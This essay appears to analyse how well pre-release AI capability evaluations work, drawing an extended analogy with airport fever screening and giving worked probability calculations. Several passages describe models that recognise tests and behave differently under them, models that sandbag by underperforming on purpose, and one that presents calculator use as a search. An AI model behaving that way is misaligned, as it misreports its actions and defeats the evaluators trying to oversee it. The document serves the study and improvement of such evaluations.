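- In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.
- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% between how often they complied with requests in the two kinds of setting it compared.
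- *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that some internal signals that researchers had read as awareness mostly reflect the standard layout of benchmark questions.

But *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* found that awareness of being tested significantly changed models' safety behaviour, to varying degrees. Most plausibly, the effect is small in many models and large in some, so a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about another. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of ability. If so, test awareness makes it harder to judge how a model will behave than what it can do.

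A model can also distort tests of ability by deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR looked for sandbagging in OpenAI's GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR warned that this approach would need considerable work as models improved.

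Further training can sometimes reveal a hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works when testers have examples of correct answers, such as known software flaws. Testers have no examples of a hacking method that no human has discovered.

A dangerous model that passes its tests is similar in some ways to a traveller who has taken a fever remedy. The traveller is still infected, but the scanner can no longer detect a fever. Neither case requires an intent to deceive. The traveller may just want to feel better, and the model may have learned in training to behave well in anything that looks like a test.

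A fever remedy wears off within hours, so a doctor can take the traveller's temperature again later, but a model's ability to recognise tests does not wear off, and newer models are better at it. The remedy also hides only the fever, so a laboratory can still find the virus, whereas a model that recognises a test could change any part of its behaviour. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may also behave worse than it would in reality because it expects no consequences, whereas a fever remedy does not give a healthy traveller a fever. Testers do have an advantage over border staff, because they can run the same model thousands of times in different settings and often read its reasoning.

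Testers can make their tests look more like real use, and Li and colleagues want them to report how recognisable each test is as a test alongside its results. Sometimes testers should reach no verdict. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment (whether its goals match what its developers intend) without substantial further experiments.

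### Dangers that nobody tested for

Testers can look only for dangers that someone has imagined, and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to check. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, because what these models can do depends on their prompts, tools and the systems around them. They add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

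A test can also miss a danger it was meant to cover. Suppose testers assume an attacker needs to write a certain kind of program, and a model fails to write it. That result is reassuring only if there is no other way to carry out the attack. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that human experts would miss. Experts who didn't know of such a threat couldn't write a test for it.

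Evaluations have gaps because testers overlook some dangers, but nobody can measure what share they miss. The best evidence of such gaps from 2026 is that OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote new evaluations after their models misbehaved in ways the existing evaluations did not cover.

The closest parallel in border screening is the MERS questionnaire in Gostic and colleagues' 2015 model, which caught no one because the risky exposures were unknown. A thermal scanner depends less on knowing the disease, because many infections cause fever. For example, the five people whom Ebola screeners in Freetown stopped from flying all had malaria.

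AI models have no known equivalent of a fever, a single sign of many different dangers. A low score on a hacking test is weak evidence that a model can't manipulate people. Testers therefore add red-teaming and a period of limited use under monitoring. Both can reveal problems that nobody has listed, but a clean result from either is hard to interpret because nobody can say what the testing covered.

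### Models that improve faster than their tests

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the time horizons of leading models are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

At that rate, a test can be out of date by the time it is ready. Suppose that the best model manages 10-hour tasks, and testers start building a set in which the hardest task takes 24 hours. If they need six months:

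time horizon after six months = 10 × 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 32 hours

The best models would now complete tasks longer than any in the new set. Six months is an assumption, but new models can arrive much faster. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

AI could in principle also speed up building tests, but so far it has helped little with designing them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to invent new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

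Fast progress also weakens the warning developers hope to get from easier tests. Several companies look for precursor abilities, less dangerous skills that they expect a model to acquire before the dangerous ones. This works if the gap between the two is large enough for a scheduled test to fall within it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently establish how large the gap is, or that it exists. A single advance in training might produce both abilities at once. Developers could test more often, but this helps only if the precursor comes first.

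A model can become dangerous between two tests. Border screening has a similar problem in a growing epidemic, because a traveller can fall ill between two airports.

The resemblance is only partial. Epidemic growth raises the share of infected travellers who are still incubating, but it doesn't change the illness in any one of them. Progress in AI makes each new model more capable, which usually makes its abilities easier to see. But a model that solves every task may be slightly or vastly more capable than the test can show. Such a score leaves the developer unable to rule out danger, rather than hiding it as incubation does, so a dangerous model gets through only if the developer releases it without adequate safeguards. Testers can also write harder tasks, while health officials can't shorten an incubation period.

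### When tests overstate the danger

Evaluations can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are much cleaner than real work. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* adds that a model may have memorised answers that leaked into its training data. Even without a leak, doing well on textbook biology questions doesn't show that a model could coach someone through dangerous laboratory work.

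Developers also make some tests deliberately strict by running them on "helpful-only" versions of a model, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests. A low score from a version that tries to help is much better evidence of inability than one from a version that refuses. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that even the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run a covert influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused such tasks.

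The best reason to trust a low score is that testers have advantages over most attackers. The testers are experts who work hard to get dangerous help from a model with few safeguards, and they may be able to train it further. Most attackers get only the guarded version, so if the experts fail, most attackers probably will too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle, but they doubt that current testing is thorough enough, and they note that states may have resources that testers lack. The testers' advantage also disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its parameters.

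Developers can leave a safety margin for what their experts missed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. It set Fable 5.1's hacking filters to block some harmless requests because the model's hacking abilities had increased.

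With these precautions, a low score has some value as evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a hidden dangerous ability. SecureBio argues that when testers have properly elicited a model's abilities and it still clearly lacks some knowledge needed to cause a particular harm, we can be more confident that it doesn't pose that risk. But SecureBio warns that wrongly clearing a model could do far more harm than a false alarm.

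A safety margin is enough only if it is larger than the improvement people later add to the model's abilities. If a score of 70% on the hacking test given to GPT-4 Turbo had counted as dangerous, the warning threshold would have had to be 5% to allow for better tools. A threshold that low would flag almost any model that could solve a few of the tasks. Nobody knew beforehand that the margin needed to be so large.

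Outsiders often can't tell how large a developer's margin is. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an exercise in which teams that included biology experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but points out that it is unclear what result would have changed the decision. He also doubts the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

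Trials with people could help testers set the margin. Volunteers attempt laboratory work with or without a model's help, which shows how far a test score translates into practical success. SecureBio suggests running a few large trials, then looking for cheap tests that would have predicted their results and that developers could use on every new model. But a large trial costs millions of dollars, and a badly designed one can fail to detect a real danger.

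## How much risk does a passed evaluation remove?

Nobody knows the sensitivity of any developer's release gate, so nobody can say how much risk a particular pass has removed. We can still calculate how much risk a pass would remove at different sensitivities. The inputs are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

### What a pass tells us about one model

Suppose 1,000 models go through a gate and 100 of them are dangerous, so that the prior, the chance that a model is dangerous before anyone tests it, is 10%. The gate has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. It lets through 50 of the dangerous models and 855 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 905 models that pass, 50 are dangerous, or 5.5%. In general, with prior p, sensitivity s and specificity c:

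chance that a passed model is dangerous = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

The top of the fraction counts the dangerous models that pass, and the bottom counts all the models that pass. If sensitivity rises to 90%, the chance that a passed model is dangerous falls to 1.2%. At the 5.8% sensitivity that Hale and colleagues estimated for Auckland airport, the chance is 9.9%, so a pass removes almost none of the risk. A gate that flagged one model in 20 at random would leave the chance at exactly 10%.

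The risk that remains after a pass depends as much on the prior, the probability that the model was dangerous before testing, as on the test. With a sensitivity of 50%, a model that passes has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous if the prior was 1%, and a 34% chance if the prior was 50%. Two people can therefore agree on how good a test is and still disagree about whether to trust a pass. Health officials can estimate their prior from infection rates where a flight began, but a developer has only its earlier models, which are a poor guide if the new one is much more capable.

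The formula can also make a gate look worse than it is. If the gate flagged half the safe models instead of 5%, only 450 safe models would pass, and the share of passed models that are dangerous would rise from 5.5% to 10%, even though the same 50 dangerous models would pass. The public's exposure depends on p(1 − s), the chance that a model is dangerous and passes, which specificity doesn't affect.

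### From models caught to risk removed

Developers often release a flagged model with safeguards, so catching a dangerous model doesn't remove all of its risk. A rough estimate multiplies three shares:

share of risk removed = share of dangers visible in a test × share of visible dangers flagged × share of harm the response prevents

If 60% of dangerous models show their danger in a test, the test flags 70% of those, and safeguards prevent 80% of the harm from flagged models, the gate removes 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%, of the risk. Perfect safeguards would raise this to 42%, and flagging every model that shows its danger would raise it to 48%. Getting every dangerous model to show its danger in the test would raise it the most, to 56%.

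A gate that catches nine out of ten dangerous models removes 90% of the risk if all ten would do equal harm. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that safety standards define risk by the severity of harm as well as its probability. If the nine models would do minor harm and the missed one would be catastrophic, the gate has removed less than 90% of the risk.

Border screening tends to miss the infected travellers who would go on to infect the most people. *A fundamental limit to the effectiveness of traveller screening with molecular tests* estimates that a laboratory test at departure would catch 47.8% of travellers with COVID-19 but prevent only 40.2% of the infections that travellers with the disease would go on to cause. For influenza, the figures are 70.9% and 59.8%. The recently infected people whom the test misses have nearly all of their infectious period ahead of them, while many of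 those it catches have almost recovered.

AI evaluations could be better or worse at catching the most dangerous models than at catching the rest. More capable models should score higher on tests of ability, so the most dangerous ones may be the easiest to flag. But the most capable models are also the best at recognising tests, and if they behave better when they recognise one, the evaluation will miss some of the most dangerous ones.

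### Adding a second test

With these numbers, a single test catches 42% of dangerous models (0.6 × 0.7) and misses 58%. If a second test were equally good and its misses were independent of the first test's, the two together would miss 58% of 58%, or 34%, and catch 66%.

If both tests look for the same signs, however, the second gets another chance only at the visible dangers:

share caught by two tests = 0.6 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 55%

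A third test raises this to 58%, and more tests can never bring it above 60%. The second test adds even less if both teams share a weakness such as poor elicitation.

Clifford, Pearson and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern when they modelled airport screening for COVID-19 in *Effectiveness of interventions targeting air travellers for delaying local outbreaks of SARS-CoV-2*. With one infected traveller per week at the start, a symptom check at departure delayed an outbreak by a median of three days, and adding the same check on arrival raised the median delay to four. A developer's five clean evaluations are likewise much better evidence if each could have found something the others could not.

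### Twenty releases

A gate has to work repeatedly. If each of 20 releases has the same prior and the gate's misses are independent:

chance that at least one dangerous model gets through = 1 − [1 − p(1 − s)]²⁰

| Sensitivity | Chance that one passed model is dangerous | Chance that at least one of 20 gets through | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 10% | 88% | 2.0 |
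| 5.8% | 9.9% | 86% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.2% | 18% | 0.2 |

A gate with 50% sensitivity halves the number of dangerous releases but still leaves a 64% chance of at least one. To get that chance below 10%, sensitivity would have to be about 95%.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because a developer reuses many of the same tests. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the tests miss every model with a certain danger, and that otherwise they catch them all. The average number of dangerous models that get through is still one, but the chance that at least one does falls to 44%. Because the tests miss either all such models or none, the developer can go a long time without any sign of trouble and then learn that several of its models are dangerous.

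Whether the 64% or the halving matters more depends on how much harm one miss can do. For an infectious disease this is calculable. Clifford and colleagues find the chance q that one infected arrival starts an outbreak by solving:

(1 + R₀q ÷ k)^(−k) = 1 − q

R₀ is the average number of people each case infects, and k describes how evenly those infections are spread across cases. A low k means that a few people cause most of them. With their central values for COVID-19, an R₀ of 2.5 and a k of 0.54, the chance that one missed traveller starts an outbreak (q) is about 46%. It is no higher because many infected people pass the virus to nobody. With three missed travellers, the chance of an outbreak rises to 84%.

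Once the virus is spreading locally, missing one more infected traveller at the border changes little. *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework* found that infected arrivals made a significant difference when the community started with no cases or the government aimed to keep cases very low. Under policies that tolerated more cases, infected arrivals hardly affected how long the country spent under strict rules, because local cases far outnumbered them.

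Similarly, the first model to give unskilled people a dangerous ability matters much more than the fifth. Missing one dangerous model may be enough to cause severe harm if the model is open-weight, since nobody can take back the copies, or if a single use could cause a catastrophe. A miss matters less when the harm builds up gradually, as with fraud, or when the developer can withdraw the model before much has happened. In those cases, a gate that stops half the dangerous releases is well worth having because it might prevent about half the harm.

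### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A model may also behave dangerously only once in thousands of uses. Say testers run it 3,000 times on tasks representative of real use and see no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, they would still get a clean result like this about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So with 95% confidence, they can rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000. A handy approximation is:

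highest failure rate still plausible = 3 ÷ number of clean runs

A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a million uses a day would fail 1,000 times a day. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million would take three million runs without a failure. Even that rate would mean one failure a day on average at the same usage.

Asking each question only once makes the problem worse, because a model's answers vary by chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around their refusals. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it answered each one once, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

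Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make it misbehave more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one-hundredth of a failure. This lets them estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the method requires access to the model's internals. They also found that harmless-looking changes in the wording of a request can shift its failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so even a good estimate for one request is a poor guide to the next.

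Another approach is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each request in a small set was to produce a harmful answer. They plotted the ten highest probabilities on a scale where the extremes fall close to a straight line, then extended the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth.

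An error of a factor of ten is large for a release decision, since a forecast of one failure a month could mean one every three days. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models receive billions of requests. They also assume that the test requests resemble the ones people will send after release, but attackers who adapt to the model have an incentive to send different ones.

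OpenAI has checked forecasts of this kind against what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They counted 20 kinds of bad reply, then repeated the counts on real conversations after the new model's release. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, built from difficult prompts, cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the simulation's typical error as a factor of 1.5.

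The simulation also avoids much of the problem of evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations, 5.4% of real ones, and nearly all of the traditional evaluations as tests.

For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, although they did better where rates had changed a lot. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

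Rare catastrophes are harder to detect. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't include what people will try once a new model makes it possible.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rarer behaviour in stages, without access to a model's internals. They send prompts, keep those that produce the worst replies, search for similar prompts and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 replies per estimate, but they measured only overlong and repetitive answers, on artificial prompts. Their estimates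 varied substantially with the set of prompts they drew from, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

All four methods make a clean test more informative about ordinary misbehaviour. None yet lets a developer rule out a one-in-a-billion disaster.

### When models outgrow their tests

The calculation for 20 releases treated each model as equally likely to be dangerous. But models become more capable over time, and the tests may not keep up. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*.

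They place danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples. The tests have a detection rate at each level, and the testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test finds danger. This estimate can be too low but never too high. If a model's true level is above a threshold that the developer cares about:

chance of missing the crossing = e^(−total detection rate between the threshold and the true level)

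In one example the threshold is 5 and the detection rate is the same at every level. By the time models reach level 10, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is just under 10%. A rate of 0.5 per level reproduces this, since e^(−0.5 × 5) is about 8%. Then Bova and colleagues suppose that testers lack the resources to write hard tests, so the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6:

chance of missing the crossing = e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) ≈ 41%

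The tests around the threshold are as good as before, but the chance of a miss is about five times higher. Quadrupling the lower-level rate brings the chance of a miss back to around 10%. If the threshold itself lies in the region with few tests, that chance is over 80%, however good the easier tests are.

Even when the tests detect that a model has crossed the threshold, they do so late, by an average of 1.5 levels at the even rate of 0.5. If each release is one level more dangerous than the last, one or two models above the threshold may already be in use by then. But a gate that misses one model is more likely to catch the next, because the next is more dangerous and so exposed to more of the tests. Treating releases as independent omits this increase in the chance of detection.

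The model also supports splitting the testing budget between tests just beyond the abilities of a developer's current models and tests for the final threshold, as Bova and colleagues recommend. A developer that runs only the first kind will fall further behind if progress speeds up. One that runs only the second won't see danger approaching and may have no safeguards ready when it arrives.

The model's numbers are invented, and real dangers don't lie on one scale. The model also ignores false alarms. Bova and colleagues found it too hard to infer detection rates from actual evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. So the model is useful for seeing how gaps in testing affect the chance of a miss, but developers can't use it to calculate their own chance.

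### What a gate does besides detecting

Detection figures don't measure all of a gate's value. A developer that expects to cross a threshold may prepare safeguards early and apply them to all its models, including dangerous ones that its tests miss. OpenAI says it has used its simulations to find blind spots in older tests and to inform safeguards and release decisions, though it doesn't say which releases changed.

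Clifford and colleagues' airport model shows how much such a side benefit could add. They assumed that posters and handouts would lead some travellers to isolate themselves and report symptoms, reducing the average number of infections per infected traveller by 25%. With one infected arrival per week, information alone delayed an outbreak by a median of one day and screening at both ends by four, but the two together delayed it by eight. Screening let fewer infected people in, and information made each of them less likely to start an outbreak. Likewise, safeguards against dangerous AI models that an evaluation misses make even a mediocre evaluation more useful. Only safeguards that the developer would not have added anyway count as a benefit of the gate.

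A gate can also change what developers build. If a dangerous score means months of delay, a company has a reason to leave dangerous material out of the training data, but also a reason to explain the score away. Bova and colleagues worry that a company facing a deadline will dismiss early warnings as false alarms and then run new tests to justify dismissing them. Either effect would be as hard to measure as deterrence at airports, because nobody counts the models developers decided not to build.

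The other possible benefit is time, but partial measures at the border delayed spread very little. Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011), in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, estimated that a 40% fall in air travel to and from Mexico delayed the virus's arrival in other countries by less than three days on average. A 90% cut would have delayed it by about two weeks. *A fundamental limit to the effectiveness of traveller screening with molecular tests* estimates that laboratory tests delay an outbreak by an average of 0.4 days for SARS, 3.5 for Ebola and 4.8 for COVID-19. In more than half of the Ebola simulations, the tests caused no delay.

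Starting screening late loses most of even this small benefit. In Clifford and colleagues' model, screening travellers at both departure and arrival gains four days, but only one if ten infected travellers are already arriving each week, and less than one if a hundred are.

A release gate can do better than this for a model it flags, because the developer can hold that model back for as long as it likes. For the industry as a whole, the border formula for delay may fit better if the number of dangerous releases grows exponentially. Nobody knows how fast that number would double. If it doubled every 3.6 months, the doubling time METR gives for time horizons, a sensitivity of 50% would delay that growth by 3.6 months and a sensitivity of 5.8% by about nine days.

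The value of the time depends on what people can finish in it. Cowling and colleagues thought one or two weeks could shorten school closures. Bajardi and colleagues judged two weeks long enough to strengthen surveillance and allocate resources, but far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. For AI, the 30 days of early access in the federal scheme may be enough for a software company to fix a flaw that a new model has found. Preparing for a model that helps people make biological weapons would take much longer. The time also runs out early if another developer releases a comparable model first.

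## Does a negative result make people less careful?

The calculations so far assume that people are as careful after a check as they would have been without it. If a negative result makes them less careful, the check removes less risk than its sensitivity suggests, and a weak check could even do harm. Health researchers use the term "false reassurance" for a drop in caution that the result doesn't justify.

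After a negative result, people may wrongly believe it proves they are not infected, feel safer, or act less safely, such as by meeting more people. Any of these can happen without the others. Someone who mistakes the result for proof may still wear a mask because shops require one, and someone who knows the test is fallible may go to a party anyway. Feeling somewhat safer is reasonable, because a negative result from any useful test means that the person is less likely to be infected. Only a change in behaviour can cancel the benefit of a check, and behaviour is harder to measure than beliefs or feelings.

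### How people read the result

In March 2021, Batteux, Bonfield and colleagues asked 1,200 British adults to imagine that they had taken a rapid COVID-19 test while feeling well (*Impact of residual risk messaging to reduce false reassurance following test-negative results*, 2022). Each participant saw one of eight messages reporting a negative result. Each message described the remaining risk in one of four ways, with or without an instruction to keep following the rules. Participants then chose the statement that best described their situation. The correct answer was "I am most likely not infectious".

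| What the message added to the negative result | Chose "most likely not infectious" | Chose "not infectious" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 45% |
| They were likely not infectious when tested | 71% | 28% |
| The same, plus "there is still a chance you may be infectious" | 89% | 10% |
| Both sentences, plus an infographic | 91% | 8% |

The National Health Service was using the second wording at the time. Adding one short sentence cut the share of people who saw no risk from 28% to 10%. Some participants may have recognised the correct answer because three of the messages contained almost the same phrase. But that can't explain the rise from 71% to 89%, because both of those messages contained the phrase.

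The misreading matters less when infection is rare. The infographic was based on assumed values of 1% for the infection rate, 50% for the test's sensitivity and 99% for its specificity. A person who tests negative would then have about a 0.5% chance of being infected, so treating the result as proof of no infection would understate the risk by half a percentage point. If 20% of people were infected, the error would be 11 points.

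The name of a test can mislead people too. Waller, Rubin and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunity Passports’ for SARS-CoV-2*, asked 1,204 people to imagine a positive result on a test for past infection. When it was called an "antibody" test, 9.8% thought they had no risk of catching the virus in future, compared with 19.1% when the same test was called an "immunity" test.

Health professionals also misjudge test results. *Perception, behaviour and communication in relation to rapid antigen detection tests* (Barjaková and Lunn, 2021) cites a review of 28 publications in which they could usually define sensitivity and specificity but were poor at working out how likely a patient was to be ill. People sometimes trust a negative result too little. In one COVID-19 study that Barjaková and Lunn describe, people overestimated how often tests miss infections.

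### What earlier reviews found

Researchers had often named false reassurance as a harm of medical screening before anyone searched thoroughly for evidence of it. Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues (2000), in *False-negative results in screening programmes*, reviewed the literature for the National Health Service. They found 420 potentially relevant papers, but most offered only anecdotes. Eight studies covered the psychological effects of negative results, and only one gave direct evidence about false negatives. It found that parents of a child with Down's syndrome were less accepting of the child, and more likely to blame others, if an antenatal test had missed the condition. That is a harm, but it doesn't show that the result made anyone less careful.

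Evidence from breast cancer was mixed. *False-negative results in screening programs* (Petticrew, Sowden and Lister-Sharp, 2001), a shorter account of the review, describes women with lumps that could be felt, whose biopsies were delayed by a negative mammogram. Their cancer was more likely to have reached the lymph nodes. A British study, however, found that a missed diagnosis made no difference to prognosis. Petticrew and colleagues concluded that false reassurance was plausible but that there was little evidence for it.

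Cooper, Harvie and French (2017) were more dismissive in a later review, *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?* They looked for trials that compared people who had received negative results with unscreened people. Nine studies reported 55 measures, including worry, perceived risk, smoking, diet and exercise. Most differences were small and few were statistically significant. The reviewers concluded that false reassurance "should not be considered a significant harm of screening".

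That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Cooper and colleagues found a high risk of bias and often invalid measures of behaviour in the studies they reviewed. People with negative results are also healthier on average than the unscreened group they are compared with, which still includes everyone with the disease. If they also had better habits before the test, that could hide a decline afterwards. The review makes a large effect on lifestyle less likely, but it provides little evidence on whether someone with a negative COVID-19 test will visit a grandparent the next day.

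### Behaviour after COVID-19 tests

Several COVID-19 studies found no drop in caution. In an experiment by Batteux and colleagues, participants rated their likelihood of taking precautions at 6.4 out of 7 on average, and the wording of the message made no significant difference. Those who thought they had no risk intended to be just as careful as those who understood the result. But the test was imaginary and England was in lockdown. Scores were also so close to the maximum that the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement from better wording.

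*Does receiving a SARS-CoV-2 antibody test result change COVID-19 protective behaviors?* (Ludema, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial with 1,076 students at Indiana University. The researchers tested everyone for antibodies, then told half of them the result within a day and the rest four weeks later. After two weeks, the two groups reported wearing masks, keeping their distance, avoiding social events and staying at home about equally often.

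This is the best-designed of the behavioural studies, but it mostly tested the opposite of false reassurance. A negative antibody result suggests a person can still catch the virus, so the reassuring result was a positive one, and only 47 students had it. Those who learned of it immediately were 18% less likely to keep their distance regularly, with a 95% interval from 40% less likely to 11% more likely, so the trial can't rule out a large drop in caution among these students. The university also required masks, and every result came with advice to keep taking precautions.

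Contacts of infected people in a British scheme could take daily tests and leave home for 24 hours after each negative one. *Engagement with daily testing instead of self-isolating in contacts of confirmed cases* reports that, as the scheme allowed, they did more non-essential activities after a negative result than on days when they were trying to isolate. But later interviews found that participants did not treat the result as conclusive. Many still kept their distance, and few had more close contact than before the testing began.

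Other studies suggest the opposite. Barjaková and Lunn describe a British experiment in which 63% of a control group intended to follow the government's guidelines, compared with 61% of people who imagined a negative test. The difference was not significant. But the share was only 56% among people who imagined a negative test with a certificate, so an official document may reassure people more than the result does.

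Jones Ritten, Thunström and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,274 students at two American universities for *Frequent mandatory COVID-19 testing may increase risky behavior*. Wyoming aimed to test on-campus undergraduates twice a week, while Idaho tested a small random sample each week. Students who took more tests went to more kinds of risky gathering, such as parties and bars, and believed more strongly that the testing programme protected them. This may be because students who spent more time on campus had both more tests and more invitations. Jones Ritten and colleagues adjusted for whether students took only online courses, but that removes only part of the difference.

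In *A Qualitative Evaluation of the Barriers and Enablers for Implementation*, a staff member at a University of Nottingham testing service describes some people offering hugs after a negative result and others telling everyone to stay away. If half the people become more careful and half less, a survey may find no change on average, but the less careful half could still cause an outbreak.

Barjaková and Lunn think some effect on behaviour is quite probable but the evidence for it is weak. That seems right, because the studies don't support a general claim that negative results make people careless, but most were too small, too hypothetical or too reliant on self-reports to rule out such an effect.

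### When a negative result changes the rules

In March and April 2021, the German town of Tübingen let people with a negative rapid test shop, go to the cinema and eat outdoors at restaurants while most of the country was in lockdown. *Is large-scale rapid CoV-2 testing a substitute for lockdowns?* (Diederichs, Glawion and colleagues, 2022) compared the surrounding county with a weighted mix of eight similar ones. Tübingen's weekly case rate rose from below 50 to almost 150 by Easter and ended up higher than in the comparison counties.

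Diederichs and colleagues estimate that the extra cases found through more testing added at most 7% to the reported figures. They conclude that the scheme increased infections because people had more contacts. The early gap between Tübingen and the other counties was barely distinguishable from chance. The study also can't separate the contacts that the town permitted from any extra risks people took because they felt safe. Local officials judged the scheme by the share of tests that came back positive, which did not rise.

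Infections in Tübingen could increase even if people understood their test results, because the town allowed more contact to those who tested negative, and some of those results were wrong. *Sense and sensitivity*, an ethical analysis of mass testing, argues that a negative result is more likely to increase transmission when it exempts people from restrictions that still apply to the untested. It therefore opposes basing such exemptions on an insensitive test.

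### How much relaxation cancels a check?

Suppose a check removes a share s of the risk, leaving 1 − s. If people relax and the remaining risk grows by a fraction g, the check achieves nothing when:

(1 − s)(1 + g) = 1

g = s ÷ (1 − s)

The weaker a check is, the less the remaining risk has to grow to cancel its benefit. At Auckland's sensitivity of 5.8%, an increase of about 6% is enough. At 50%, the remaining risk would have to double, and at 90% it would have to grow tenfold. These increases are averages across all the remaining risk. If only a fifth of that risk came from people who relaxed, that fifth would have to grow by about 31% to cancel the benefit of Auckland's check.

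People may relax less after a check they know is weak. But they can't see how sensitive a check is, and scanners and uniformed staff may make airport screening look more reliable than it is. None of the behavioural studies above followed travellers after an airport check, so we don't know whether entry screening makes people less careful.

*SARS-CoV-2 screening* (Skittrall, 2021) modelled what could happen if mass testing made people less careful. In the model, daily tests with rapid results and perfect cooperation prevent 70% of transmission. Weekly tests, with ordinary laboratory delays and people who skip tests or don't isolate, prevent only about 7%.

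In that realistic version, everyone with minor symptoms at first isolates without waiting for a test. Skittrall then supposes that the screening programme reassures them and they carry on as usual. The table sets transmission without screening at 100. The figure of 123 is calculated from Skittrall's other figures.

| People with minor symptoms | Transmission without screening | Transmission with screening | Apparent effect of screening |
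|---|---|---|---|
| All isolate | 100 | 93.3 | −6.7% |
| None isolate | 123 | 113.7 | −7.3% |

If the programme causes the change in behaviour, transmission rises by 13.7%, from 100 to 113.7. But officials who compare the two figures in the bottom row will think that screening has cut transmission by 7.3%, slightly more than before. Screening appears to work better because people who don't isolate stay in circulation longer, so there is more transmission for the tests to prevent.

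The programme becomes useless if about a third of people with minor symptoms stop isolating, and harmful if more do. By the break-even formula, it stops helping once the 93.3 grows by about 7%, and the 93.3 would grow by 22% if everyone with minor symptoms stopped isolating.

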